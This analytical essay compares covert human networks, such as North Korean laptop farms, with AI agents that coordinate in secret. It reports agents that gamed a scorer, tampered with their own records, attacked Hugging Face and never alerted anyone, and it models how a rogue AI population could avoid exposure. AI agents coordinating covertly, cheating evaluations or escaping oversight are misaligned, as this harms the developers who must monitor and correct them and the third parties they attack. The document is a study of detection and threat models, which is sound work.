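Gerut (2025) reported that Christina Chapman of Arizona, whose home served workers seeking jobs at 309 companies, pleaded guilty but said she had helped North Korea unwittingly. Helpers have a reason to say so before sentencing, but the workers also lie to the people they recruit. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) summarises an FBI warning that recruiters usually pose as Chinese or other East Asian nationals who need a temporary presence in America, or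 as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. The recruiters look for Americans who are short of money and offer them small jobs, such as hosting a laptop.

It can be hard to tell what a helper knew. In 2024 Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security firm DTEX, worked with a partner who set up a front company and advertised jobs. One applicant said he lived in Texas but seemed to know nothing about it, so the investigators told him to come in and prove his identity. To their surprise, a real American, whom Gerut calls David, arrived with a valid identity card. Barnhart thought David was a student earning extra money who may not have understood the arrangement. A second American, Aaron, then received the company's laptop in Minnesota. Both men denied knowing about any scheme, and David said that someone had stolen his identity.

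In this case the employer was also an outsider, and the North Koreans could not know that investigators were behind it. They had to apply to many unfamiliar companies to find work, much as a dealer has to sell to strangers.

### How the schemes came to light

The public records contain more about how investigators ended these schemes than about what first made them suspicious. Knoot took part for about 13 months, until the FBI searched his home in August 2023. Prince took part for about four years. Two Americans charged in October 2026 had allegedly hosted laptops since 2019.

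Chapman's case is the clearest example of a helper attracting attention by serving too many workers. Fox News reports that investigators noticed that dozens of remote employees had given the same Arizona address, and that people were using company systems from countries where the employees had supposedly never been. Officers who raided the house in 2023 found 90 laptops. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

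Later searches found fewer machines at each location. In October 2024, investigators found just over 70 laptops and other devices at eight locations connected to Kejia Wang's group, or about nine per location. In June 2025, the FBI found about 137 laptops at 21 locations, or between six and seven per location. In September 2026, officers seized 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, or fewer than five per home.

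The workers may have spread their laptops out so that they would lose fewer in each search. If so, they needed more helpers, any of whom might talk. But large laptop farms are easier to notice, so the trend could also come from the FBI finding those first and smaller ones later.

These records leave out the workers nobody found, but the money gives a rough idea of the scale. The schemes run with the help of Chapman, Kejia Wang's group, the three men in the November 2025 case, Prince, Knoot and the two Americans charged in October 2026 brought in about $28 million over several years. Gerut cites an estimate from international sanctions monitors that the workers earn $250 million to $600 million a year. Even at the low end of that estimate, $28 million is only about 11% of a single year's earnings. The estimate covers victims in 40 countries, and there have been other prosecutions, so this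 isn't a detection rate for workers in the United States. It does suggest that exposing helpers has not stopped most of the business.

Even when investigators identify a helper, the workers may keep using the helper's name. Barnhart's team told the authorities about David and Aaron, but as far as he knew, nobody had acted. In early 2026 a colleague found both names listed as board members of an employment company that was a front for North Korean workers. Barnhart linked both identities and a third to one North Korean worker. If investigators had exposed one of the three, that worker would have lost one job but could have kept working under the other two names.

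The workers also appear to be using more outsiders than before. According to the FBI warning that Greig describes, they now pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs, attend interviews and sometimes do the work. They also need people to move the money. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians, each accused of laundering about $3.5 million for North Korean companies.

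Some identity suppliers create the same shared risk as a telephone company. Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen American identities that helped workers get jobs at 40 companies. He received five years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Someone investigating Didenko could learn about many clients who were otherwise unconnected.

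### When an intermediary protects the network

An intermediary can also keep investigators away from more important people. The boss of the Chalonero group was a fugitive who never spoke on the telephone. He gave orders at meetings with a few trusted people, including his son, who dealt with everyone else. This limited what police could record, but the court still identified him as the boss. Calderoni lists all five of the group's bosses as arrested.

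Calderoni found some evidence that high-status traffickers, those whom others treated with respect, kept their distance from daily business. In Chalonero, the three high-status traffickers averaged about seven contacts each, and the six of medium status averaged 14. In Stupor Mundi, high-status convicts received about nine years on average, and medium-status convicts just over 12. But those two groups had only seven and five people, so one or two harsh sentences could explain the gap.

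The North Koreans' helpers protect the workers better, partly because the workers are abroad. A helper who believes he is hosting a laptop for a Ukrainian refugee cannot tell the FBI who is really using it. If a helper can identify ten workers and has a 5% chance of exposing them in a given year, he will expose half a worker a year on average. A helper who can identify only two workers is safer for the network if his chance of exposing them is below 25%.

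That calculation includes only what a helper knows, but investigators can also search the helper's belongings. The laptops in Chapman's house were arranged to let her track which one belonged to which worker, so investigators could learn a good deal from the room even if she understood little about the scheme. EncroChat's customers were exposed in the same way on a larger scale, because the company's equipment carried far more information about them than its staff knew.

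A helper who hasn't knowingly done anything wrong also has no reason to keep quiet. By contrast, after the FBI searched Knoot's home, he destroyed evidence and made false statements, which protected the workers as well as himself. After Gerut contacted him, David checked his tax records, found ten jobs in his name that he said he had never held, and reported them to the authorities. The first of those jobs dated from about five years earlier.

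## Do AI agents that coordinate in secret get exposed or inform on each other?

David, the American in the North Korean jobs case, went to the authorities after he learned what others had done in his name. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own using tools such as a web browser, can also learn what the agents around it are doing. In two incidents in 2026, agents built by OpenAI coordinated in ways the company had not permitted and left thousands of messages that people later read.

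### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the rest. But they all fetched software from the same internal server, and some used it to leave messages for one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The first message, on 8 July, was a request for help with a task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had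 sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Most of these agents were stuck. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers but thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the supposed scorer worked.

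### Who did what

About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget for working on it. The newcomer set out to delegate, and while active it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

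It had influence, but it did not hold Ana's position in the five-person star, because any agent could read the board and write to any other. Different agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, but so many ordinary members stopped at the same moment that the effect of losing the coordinators can't be separated from the effect of losing the others.

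The agents also developed rules for working together, which included claiming jobs, asking others to hold off, and vetoing plans. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first obeyed. The rules did not always work well, and one agent announced a risky plan but allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

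Anyone on the board could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but only 429 messages had been signed by 13 July. Unlike human conspirators, who mostly recruit friends and relatives, these agents took instructions from strangers within minutes of finding the board. An investigator who joined the board could probably have misled many of them.

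### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the board's experiments could end an agent's run or make its task impossible. The coordinator told certain agents to act as recruiters, who looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. In one case, an agent asked another to try something that might crash it permanently. The volunteer announced the test and never posted again, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

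Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model of criminal organisations would not predict this. In the model, members cooperate because they expect future benefits or fear punishment, and an agent about to stop running has little reason to care about either.

The agents may have volunteered partly because they had little to lose. Many had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In the model, someone who loses almost nothing by helping cooperates without any threat.

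The reasons agents gave for joining the attack also suggest that most expected to benefit. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help peers or the group. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, since agents often shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing.

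Training may account for some of this. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. The agents had never met, but their shared training was roughly comparable to the shared history of cousins or schoolmates in a human network.

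### Did any agent alert a person?

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that they or others were doing something OpenAI had not intended, so they had something to report. One refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for entries in which an agent considered alerting a person or tried to. The search returned ten hits, some of which were false alarms. Between three and six agents, or 0.2–0.5% of the transcripts, had considered alerting someone, but none did.

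One agent found exposed passwords and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach but noted that there was no user to tell. Others took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority. For example, an agent that saw a private key in some logs asked the board to contain the exposure urgently.

The method leaves some doubt about these figures. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. In an early search for deception, it also overlooked the agents' tampering with their own records, which a later search found in at least 96 transcripts. The search for alerts may therefore have missed agents that briefly considered sending one, but it probably didn't miss many that did, since sending one would have required a series of actions.

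The lack of an obvious channel for reporting also matters. A human employee knows who the manager is, but these agents had no user to tell and no address to write to. Those that considered sending an alert did not look for a way to do it, although agents on the board were willing to search for days for a way to fool the scorer. An experiment could test whether agents are unable or unwilling to report by giving half of them a simple button for reporting problems and comparing how many in each half tried to report.

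### Copies of one model are not independent informants

If 1,200 agents had each decided independently whether to inform, at least one should have done so, even if each was very unlikely to. But copies of the same model in the same situation may nearly all make the same choice.

Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of alerting someone. In the first column below, the agents decide independently. In the second, there is a 10% chance that the model is a type that sometimes reports secret coordination. If it is, each copy has a 5% chance of reporting it; otherwise none will.

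| Agents | Chance of at least one alert, independent | Chance of at least one alert, shared disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.9% |
| 1,200 | 99.8% | 10% |

If agents share the same disposition to report or stay silent, growing the group beyond a hundred or so adds almost no risk of an informant. The silence of 1,200 agents is then closer to one observation than to 1,200, and it is weak evidence of how a different model would behave. A group that mixed models from several companies would be a better test. It might also be less safe for its members, since only one of the models would need to be disposed to report.

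### The German wiki

The second incident began before the first but became public after it. On 4 September 2026, researchers working with Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. People had edited the wiki only 20 times in the previous decade.

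The agents were answering timed questions by searching the web. They usually had five questions in a row, with plenty of time for the first but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others. OpenAI had meant to let them read the internet but not write to it, yet they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Answers that other agents had already posted were very valuable when time was this short.

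Posting started on 24 May and jumped on 16 June, when agents began to address one another directly. By 19 June one agent had noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages, and it made a backup. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The posts stopped the next day, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had found the board and intervened.

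OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own only after publication, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It did not say when it had learned of the activity. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. So the only known informants in either incident were human. The wiki posts don't include the agents' private reasoning, which remains with OpenAI, so they can't show whether any agent there considered informing.

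### Names and repeated phrases

The wiki agents did little to disguise where they came from. Nolan reports that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud computers, which OpenAI often uses, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Many other companies rent the same computers, so without the names, the edits' source would have been weak evidence of a link to OpenAI.

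Within hours of the report, a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and phrases that the wiki agents reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. Most had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of them to any company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a high school chemistry wiki with nearly 30 edits by agents, and text-sharing sites with more than 100 messages about a single task. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had logged tens of thousands of the agents' requests, including the text of some queries.

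One discovery led to others, as when police search an arrested man's phone, but here nobody had to be caught first, because anyone could look up the phrases with a search engine.

Shared phrases can also suggest connections that never existed. In the July incident, two agents separately invented the same kind of personal mailbox about five hours apart. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so two groups that use the same odd expression may never have been in contact. The July messages began with "zz", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the wiki explains the prefix. The researchers who found the wiki nevertheless think its agents were a separate group. The habit could have passed between the groups through training, or each group could have invented it independently.

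### From the first signal to the first action

People at OpenAI saw signs of the internal message boards long before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had begun leaving notes on the software server in mid-May, on an earlier board than the July one.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board | Agents went on using it into late June |
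| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a test whose agents used the board, and let the test run |
| 4 July | Heavy agent traffic brought the server down | OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring connected several suspicious signals | It shut the agents out |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test, and on 20 July linked its agents to the attack |

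Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the shutdown. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and said that leaders responsible for security incidents had not grasped the board's importance in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signals and failed to act on others.

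A covert network can survive being seen if nobody who sees it understands its significance, although theories of such networks usually treat exposure as a single event after which the authorities act. In this case, people who could have stopped the agents saw the board, identified it correctly and decided that it didn't matter. Frederic Whitehurst's superiors at the FBI had likewise ignored his letters for years.

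Once OpenAI investigated, it could learn almost everything, because it ran the computers and so had the contents of the board and the transcripts of the agents that used it. Complete transcripts reveal nearly every contact. In that case, the network that would score best in Lindelauf and colleagues' model is one with as few ties as possible. The agents instead used a board where a single reader could see nearly everything.

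The agents in the July incident were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, so they had little reason to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about getting past automated checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. The incident therefore isn't evidence of how agents would organise if they expected people to look for them. Agents running on computers that no developer controlled might also leave no transcripts to read.

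### Did more agents and messages bring exposure sooner?

The known groups can be compared by how long they lasted before someone intervened.

| Group | Recorded activity | Time from first messages to intervention |
|---|---|---|
| First internal board | Not published | About 53 days, until OpenAI took the server offline |
| German wiki | About 18,000 posts | 29 days, until posting suddenly stopped |
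| July board | More than 70,000 messages and files | 5 days until Hugging Face shut the agents out, 12 until OpenAI acted |
| Chemistry wiki | Nearly 30 edits | None known; researchers found it in September |

The busiest group met resistance soonest, and the smallest went unnoticed for months. The timing of the wiki incident also fits this pattern. Posting continued at a low level for 23 days and then surged, and OpenAI-linked visitors arrived five days after the surge.

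Volume clearly contributed to July's server failure, although the traffic included much more than messages. It is less clear that messages exposed the July board, since the thousands of posts in its first days triggered no alert. The agents drew attention when they broke into another company, whose security staff had every reason to investigate. START similarly found that terrorist plots succeeded less often when they involved more preparations, but not when they involved more participants. A large group that only exchanged answers might have lasted longer.

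OpenAI was also more alert by mid-July, after the server failure and Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July. The same board might have lasted much longer in May. Reuters reported that the researchers who found the wiki were already searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity in late August, so the size of the wiki group doesn't explain why they were looking.

At least one agent may have considered the tradeoff. After finding a useful method, it thought about keeping it off the board for a while "to avoid swarm and service patch". Wijk and colleagues read this as a worry that if many agents used the method, people would notice and fix the flaw it relied on. They also think a fix was unlikely to come in time to affect this agent. Most agents seem to have shared what they found without weighing the tradeoff.

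The agents worked so fast that secrecy mattered less to them. They went from running their first commands on Hugging Face's computers to controlling parts of several systems in under 13 hours, and most had stopped running a week before OpenAI's alert on 19 July. A drug ring has achieved very little if police uncover it after twelve days, but these agents had done most of their work in four days. A higher risk of exposure matters to such a fast group only if someone can respond within hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

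Four groups from one company are too few to establish a rule, and small groups are the least likely to appear in any comparison. The volunteers found the chemistry wiki only because a much larger group had used the same names and phrases elsewhere. A small group with no such connection could still be unknown. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled mostly from what companies have published, similarly cautions that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

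## Would an AI population that depends on people face the same tradeoff?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, and the company could stop them by ending a test. A population of AI agents outside any developer's control would have to find its own computers and pay for them. Its suppliers, customers and hired helpers might report it, much as North Korea's IT workers depended on Americans who could lead the FBI to them.

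### What would the agents need people for?

AI agents would need people mostly as a source of income. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024), an essay sceptical that agents could spread by themselves, lists online work they might do, such as freelance writing, programming and finding security flaws for a reward. Rohlf thought this work would probably earn enough to keep an agent running, but not enough to train new models.

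Early tests of whether AI agents can earn money went badly. In a video about METR's research, Wiblin (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Andon Labs put another AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days. Both trials took place in May 2026 or earlier. Models have improved a lot since, so these results probably understate what the best agents could earn by December.

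Customers can pay for an AI's work without knowing it. Wannenmacher (2026), in *4.700 KI-Personas schrieben in Dating-Apps gegen Bezahlung*, reports that more than 20 dating apps charged people to chat with supposed partners. According to Anthropic, about three-quarters of the visible profiles were AI characters. Although AI could write the messages, the apps still needed people to pay for them.

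Agents would also need somewhere to keep their money. Rohlf suggests that cryptocurrency and some online payment services would work, but that an ordinary bank account would probably require a stolen identity. Someone with a real account could help instead, and recruiting such people seems fairly easy. *Homeoffice-Job macht das Privatkonto zur Durchlaufstation* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes a September 2026 warning from Germany's financial regulator about supposed work-from-home jobs in which applicants pass other people's money through their own accounts or exchange it for cryptocurrency.

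How much physical help agents need depends on where they run. Agents that rent computers in a data centre can leave repairs to its staff, but agents with their own machines need somebody to install the machines and replace broken parts.

Agents that stole computing power would not need suppliers, but their victims would have more reason to complain than a supplier would. Live in the Future describes tests by Palisade Research in which agents tried to copy themselves onto deliberately vulnerable computers that lacked the intrusion defences a real target might have.

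By late 2026, agents could do much of the writing, programming and technical work that a human ring would need staff to do, but they still needed people who had a legal identity, a body or money to spend.

### A market where agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs such as collecting a package or photographing a shop. An agent can search profiles, post a job and choose a worker without anyone opening the website. In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law* (2026) cited the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups. By December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

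These numbers are a poor guide to how many people found work. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. In February an independent researcher, Christopher Helm, found that anyone could download the platform's internal data without a password. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. Die Zeit also spoke to three people who had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them. All three had approached the bot themselves and dealt with it on the social network X instead of through RentAHuman.

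Other early accounts are consistent with this. In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), an Ars Technica reporter earned nothing. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. The median listing drew 29 applications, but almost none of the places were filled. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired.

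There may be more real work now. On the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, the founders describe collecting data for AI and robotics companies and helping to run a laundromat managed by an AI. They have an interest in making the business look active, and they don't say how many people have been hired.

It is also hard to tell how many of the employers are AI agents. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that people post jobs too. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software. One account posted 20 jobs under three names, typically 28 seconds apart. That looks automated, but a person could have written the program and chosen the jobs. JURIST points out that the agent usually works for a company or developer that connected it to the platform.

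No independent AI population is yet known to have hired people through RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar considered whether some agents were hiring in ways their owners had not approved. They found a few suggestive cases, such as an assistant that seemed to be posting programming jobs from inside someone's code editor, but couldn't rule out that a person was directing it.

### Would a hired worker report anything?

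The platform told workers little about who was hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 listings described the employer as "human", including all 99 that came through software channels. Workers also saw only the immediate task. One automated system asked people to call a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address, where software apparently collected it without anyone reading it. A caller could do this job many times without learning what the information was for.

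But a worker can report a fraud without recognising that an AI is behind it. Some of the jobs were obviously suspicious, including one that involved posing as another person in job interviews and daily meetings. Mehta and Deshkumar found that jobs openly asking for fraudulent accounts stayed online and drew applicants, with one drawing 87.

No worker is publicly known to have reported a job on RentAHuman. This is weak evidence that workers keep quiet, because so few of them were hired. If 100 people had done jobs that deserved a report, and each had a 1% chance of making one, there would still be a 37% chance of no reports. Some people may also have complained privately to the platform, and others may have seen a suspicious listing and skipped it.

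Unpaid workers have a separate reason to complain. RentAHuman holds the payment until the client approves proof of the work. When Mehta or Deshkumar tried a harmless job, following a public Instagram page, the client got the follow but never accepted the application or paid. A worker in this position might complain to the platform, which might then look at what else the client had posted.

The platform could also act without waiting for a complaint. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting suspicious listings, using signs such as a request to move the conversation elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, with only one false alarm. This test was easier than real use would be, because they wrote the rules after studying the same listings, and clients might word their jobs differently once they knew the rules.

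A marketplace therefore creates the same kind of shared risk as EncroChat, an encrypted phone company whose customers were exposed together by police. Fifty workers who have never met can each reveal only one small job, but the company that connected them has a record of all fifty jobs.

### Copies that don't inform

None of the roughly 1,200 agents in the July incident alerted a person, so an AI population might have no internal informants. The authorities might also find it harder to recruit them because, as Rohlf puts it, "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." Cartel members confess to avoid fines, and traffickers testify to shorten their sentences, but an agent may not care about fines or prison.

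The people who work for the agents can still go to prison, so the authorities could offer them the usual deals, such as a lighter sentence in exchange for information. The risk of informing therefore moves from members to outsiders, who may know much less than members would.

Developers could also train their models to report secret coordination even when no one threatens or rewards them. If the training worked, nearly every copy would be a potential informant. Such a population could hardly grow, whereas a human ring can often find recruits who will stay silent. The risk from informants could therefore be much lower or much higher than in a human group, depending on the model.

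### What one captured copy could reveal

An arrested trafficker can lie, forget or refuse to talk. Investigators who obtained a working copy of an agent, including its model and saved notes, could question it thousands of times, resetting it each time. They could also test how it responded to a closed account or a message from a stranger. What they learned would largely apply to every other agent running the same model, including those it had never contacted.

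The scoring model of Lindelauf and colleagues leaves out this kind of exposure, because a captured member in their model gives away only direct contacts. Suppose a population has 200 agents with six ties each, and a captured agent gives away half of its contacts. Its capture exposes four agents, including itself. If studying it also gives investigators a 10% chance of recognising each of the 193 agents it never dealt with, they will find about 19 more. Removing ties would not protect those 19.

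Investigators who know how an agent behaves would still need logs, payment records or websites to search in order to find it. Copies with different instructions and memories may also behave less alike than they do in the example.

Mixing several models in a population would limit what capturing one agent revealed about the others, but it would also make the population more likely to include a model disposed to inform on the others. Human groups face a weaker version of this choice. Cousins from one village are less likely than strangers to betray each other, but police who identify one of them know where to look for the rest.

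### Messages and the machines that carry them

Agents on separate computers have to send data to communicate, and some machine has to carry or store it, whereas people can meet in a park and leave nothing in writing. Encryption can hide a message's contents but usually not the fact that two computers were in contact.

Who can read the records depends on where the agents run. If they use a company's model over the internet, the company receives every request and can cut them off. If they run their own copies on rented computers, the owner of the computers sees at least the payments and the network traffic. Agents on their own hardware would avoid both companies, but they would need a building, electricity and someone to look after the machines. Each arrangement exposes the agents to someone, though that person might not recognise what they were doing.

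Copies of one model might need fewer messages than people do, because they often reach the same decision separately. But the agents in the July incident still communicated a lot, even though they thought alike.

### A worked example

The routes to exposure can be combined in a simple calculation. All the rates below are invented, and they show only how the parts fit together. Suppose that exposure comes from members who inform, ties that someone notices and outsiders who report, at a total yearly rate of

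r = 0.001 × members + 0.0002 × ties + 0.002 × outsiders

If the exposure rate r is constant through the year, the chance of staying unexposed for that year is e^(−r). A human ring with 200 members, 600 ties and 50 outsiders has a rate of 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.42, and e^(−0.42) is 0.66. An AI population of the same size with no internal informants doesn't have the 0.2 from members, so its rate is 0.22.

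| | Members | Ties | Outsiders | Yearly rate | Chance of surviving the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ring | 200 | 600 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| AI population | 200 | 600 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Human ring, ten times larger | 2,000 | 6,000 | 500 | 4.2 | 0.015 |
| AI population, ten times larger | 2,000 | 6,000 | 500 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| Larger AI population, fewer outsiders | 2,000 | 6,000 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.25 |

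The AI population is safer at either size, but growth still endangers it. Cutting the outsiders from 500 to 100 more than doubles its chance of survival, to 0.25. Removing the rest would raise it only to 0.30, because with 100 outsiders nearly all the risk already comes from ties. Dense coordination would endanger the population more than growth does. If all 200 agents in the smaller population dealt directly with one another, they would have 19,900 ties and a 0.017 chance of survival.

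The comparison with people also assumes that a tie carries the same risk in both groups. If agents exchange far more messages, and each message adds risk, their ties are riskier. The smaller AI population loses its advantage once each of its ties is about 2.7 times as risky as a human one. At ten times the risk, its probability of surviving the year is 0.27, compared with 0.66 for the human ring.

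Setting the agents' informant rate to zero is also a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the model has a 10% chance of being a type that informs, and that each copy of that type informs at a yearly rate of 0.01. The average rate per member is then 0.001, the same as in the human ring. But the larger AI population, with 500 outsiders, survives with probability 0.10, compared with 0.015 for the larger ring. This is because the copies are all the same type, so there is a 90% chance that none of them inform. If they are the type that informs, the population is almost certain to be exposed.

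A group can survive exposure, but this formula, like Grimes's, treats any exposure as the end of the group. An AI population could replace lost members by copying the remaining ones, as long as it had computers to run them on. Its human helpers might be harder to replace. A population that lost the only person with a bank account could be stuck, as the Cicala drug ring was without N3's trucks.

### How large could such a population become?

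METR uses the term "rogue replication" for the threat of AI systems getting and keeping the resources to operate independently of people and avoid being shut down. Its 2024 analysis found no decisive barrier to capable enough agents eventually doing this, but METR has been more cautious in its claims about particular models.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it considered rogue replication very unlikely over the following six months. It expected that agents would have to be far more reliable when police and companies' fraud teams were looking for them, and it had found that agents did worse in messy real situations than in tests. METR projected, using deliberately aggressive assumptions, that by April 2026 OpenAI's agents might have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but it thought that would still not be enough for rogue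 replication.

The next assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was less reassuring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make them highly robust against security measures. It expected that to change substantially within months. The July incident involved far more agents than "small" suggests, although they still depended on OpenAI's computers.

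Wiblin argues that a population is harder to sustain than to start because more things must go right. An agent may be excellent at each step and still fail over several weeks. If hiding took 50 steps and an agent got each one right 98% of the time, it would complete them all 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would do so 95% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore let a population that is usually caught escape detection most of the time, which makes METR's earlier forecasts a poor guide to 2027.

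Rohlf doubts that agents would get far even if they were capable. Large models need specialised chips, which are expensive and harder to find than ordinary computers. Crime can pay for them (he puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million), but it attracts police and security researchers. He also compares AI replication with computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Early worms could reach a double-digit percentage of the internet's computers within hours. Worms became rarer partly because detection improved, repairs became faster, the internet became more varied, and attackers preferred stealth to the attention that worms draw.

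The worms needed no customers or helpers, yet their growth exposed them because thousands of machines were behaving in the same unusual way. An AI population could vary its behaviour more than a worm can, but copies of one model would still behave alike in some ways.

In October 2024, Rohlf wrote that no existing model had the sophisticated, real-time hacking skills an escaped AI would need. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown such skills, but his points about cost and unwanted attention don't depend on that claim. Better agents may earn more and make fewer mistakes, but they still have to run on somebody's machines.

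Writers of scenarios about escaped AI often assume that it would recruit people. In one, an AI manipulates criminal groups and cults into helping it rebuild industry, and in another it raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme that gets past identity checks. These stories are not evidence that recruitment would work. But the calculation above leaves out the possibility of a cult that knows it serves an AI, whose followers would be closer to members than to contractors. They might be loyal, but they could also quarrel, lose faith or accept a plea deal. If the larger population in the example had 200 such followers, and each informed at the human rate, its yearly rate would rise by 0.2, as much as 100 ordinary outsiders would add.

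### Where do these views part?

Much of the disagreement is about how many outsiders each additional agent requires, how likely each outsider is to report, and how likely anyone is to act on a report. These three quantities multiply, so one very low value can offset high values for the other two.

The number of outsiders an AI population needs depends heavily on how it earns money. Suppose each agent costs $10,000 a year to run, so 2,000 agents cost $20 million. The population could raise that from 200,000 customers paying $100 a year each, or from four ransom payments of the size Rohlf gives. The need for outsiders therefore looks like a much smaller barrier to someone who assumes the money comes from ransoms than to someone who assumes it comes from customers.

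But victims are more likely to report than customers are. A company that has lost $5 million may well call the police, while a customer who is happy with a translation has no reason to. For 200,000 customers to add no more risk than the 100 outsiders in the example, each could have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of exposing the population. That might be realistic for people who buy ordinary services and suspect nothing. The chance would be much higher if the agents cheated their customers, or if payment companies regularly checked sellers' identities. Each customer for honest work would thus add less risk than a victim, but the agents would need many more customers than victims.

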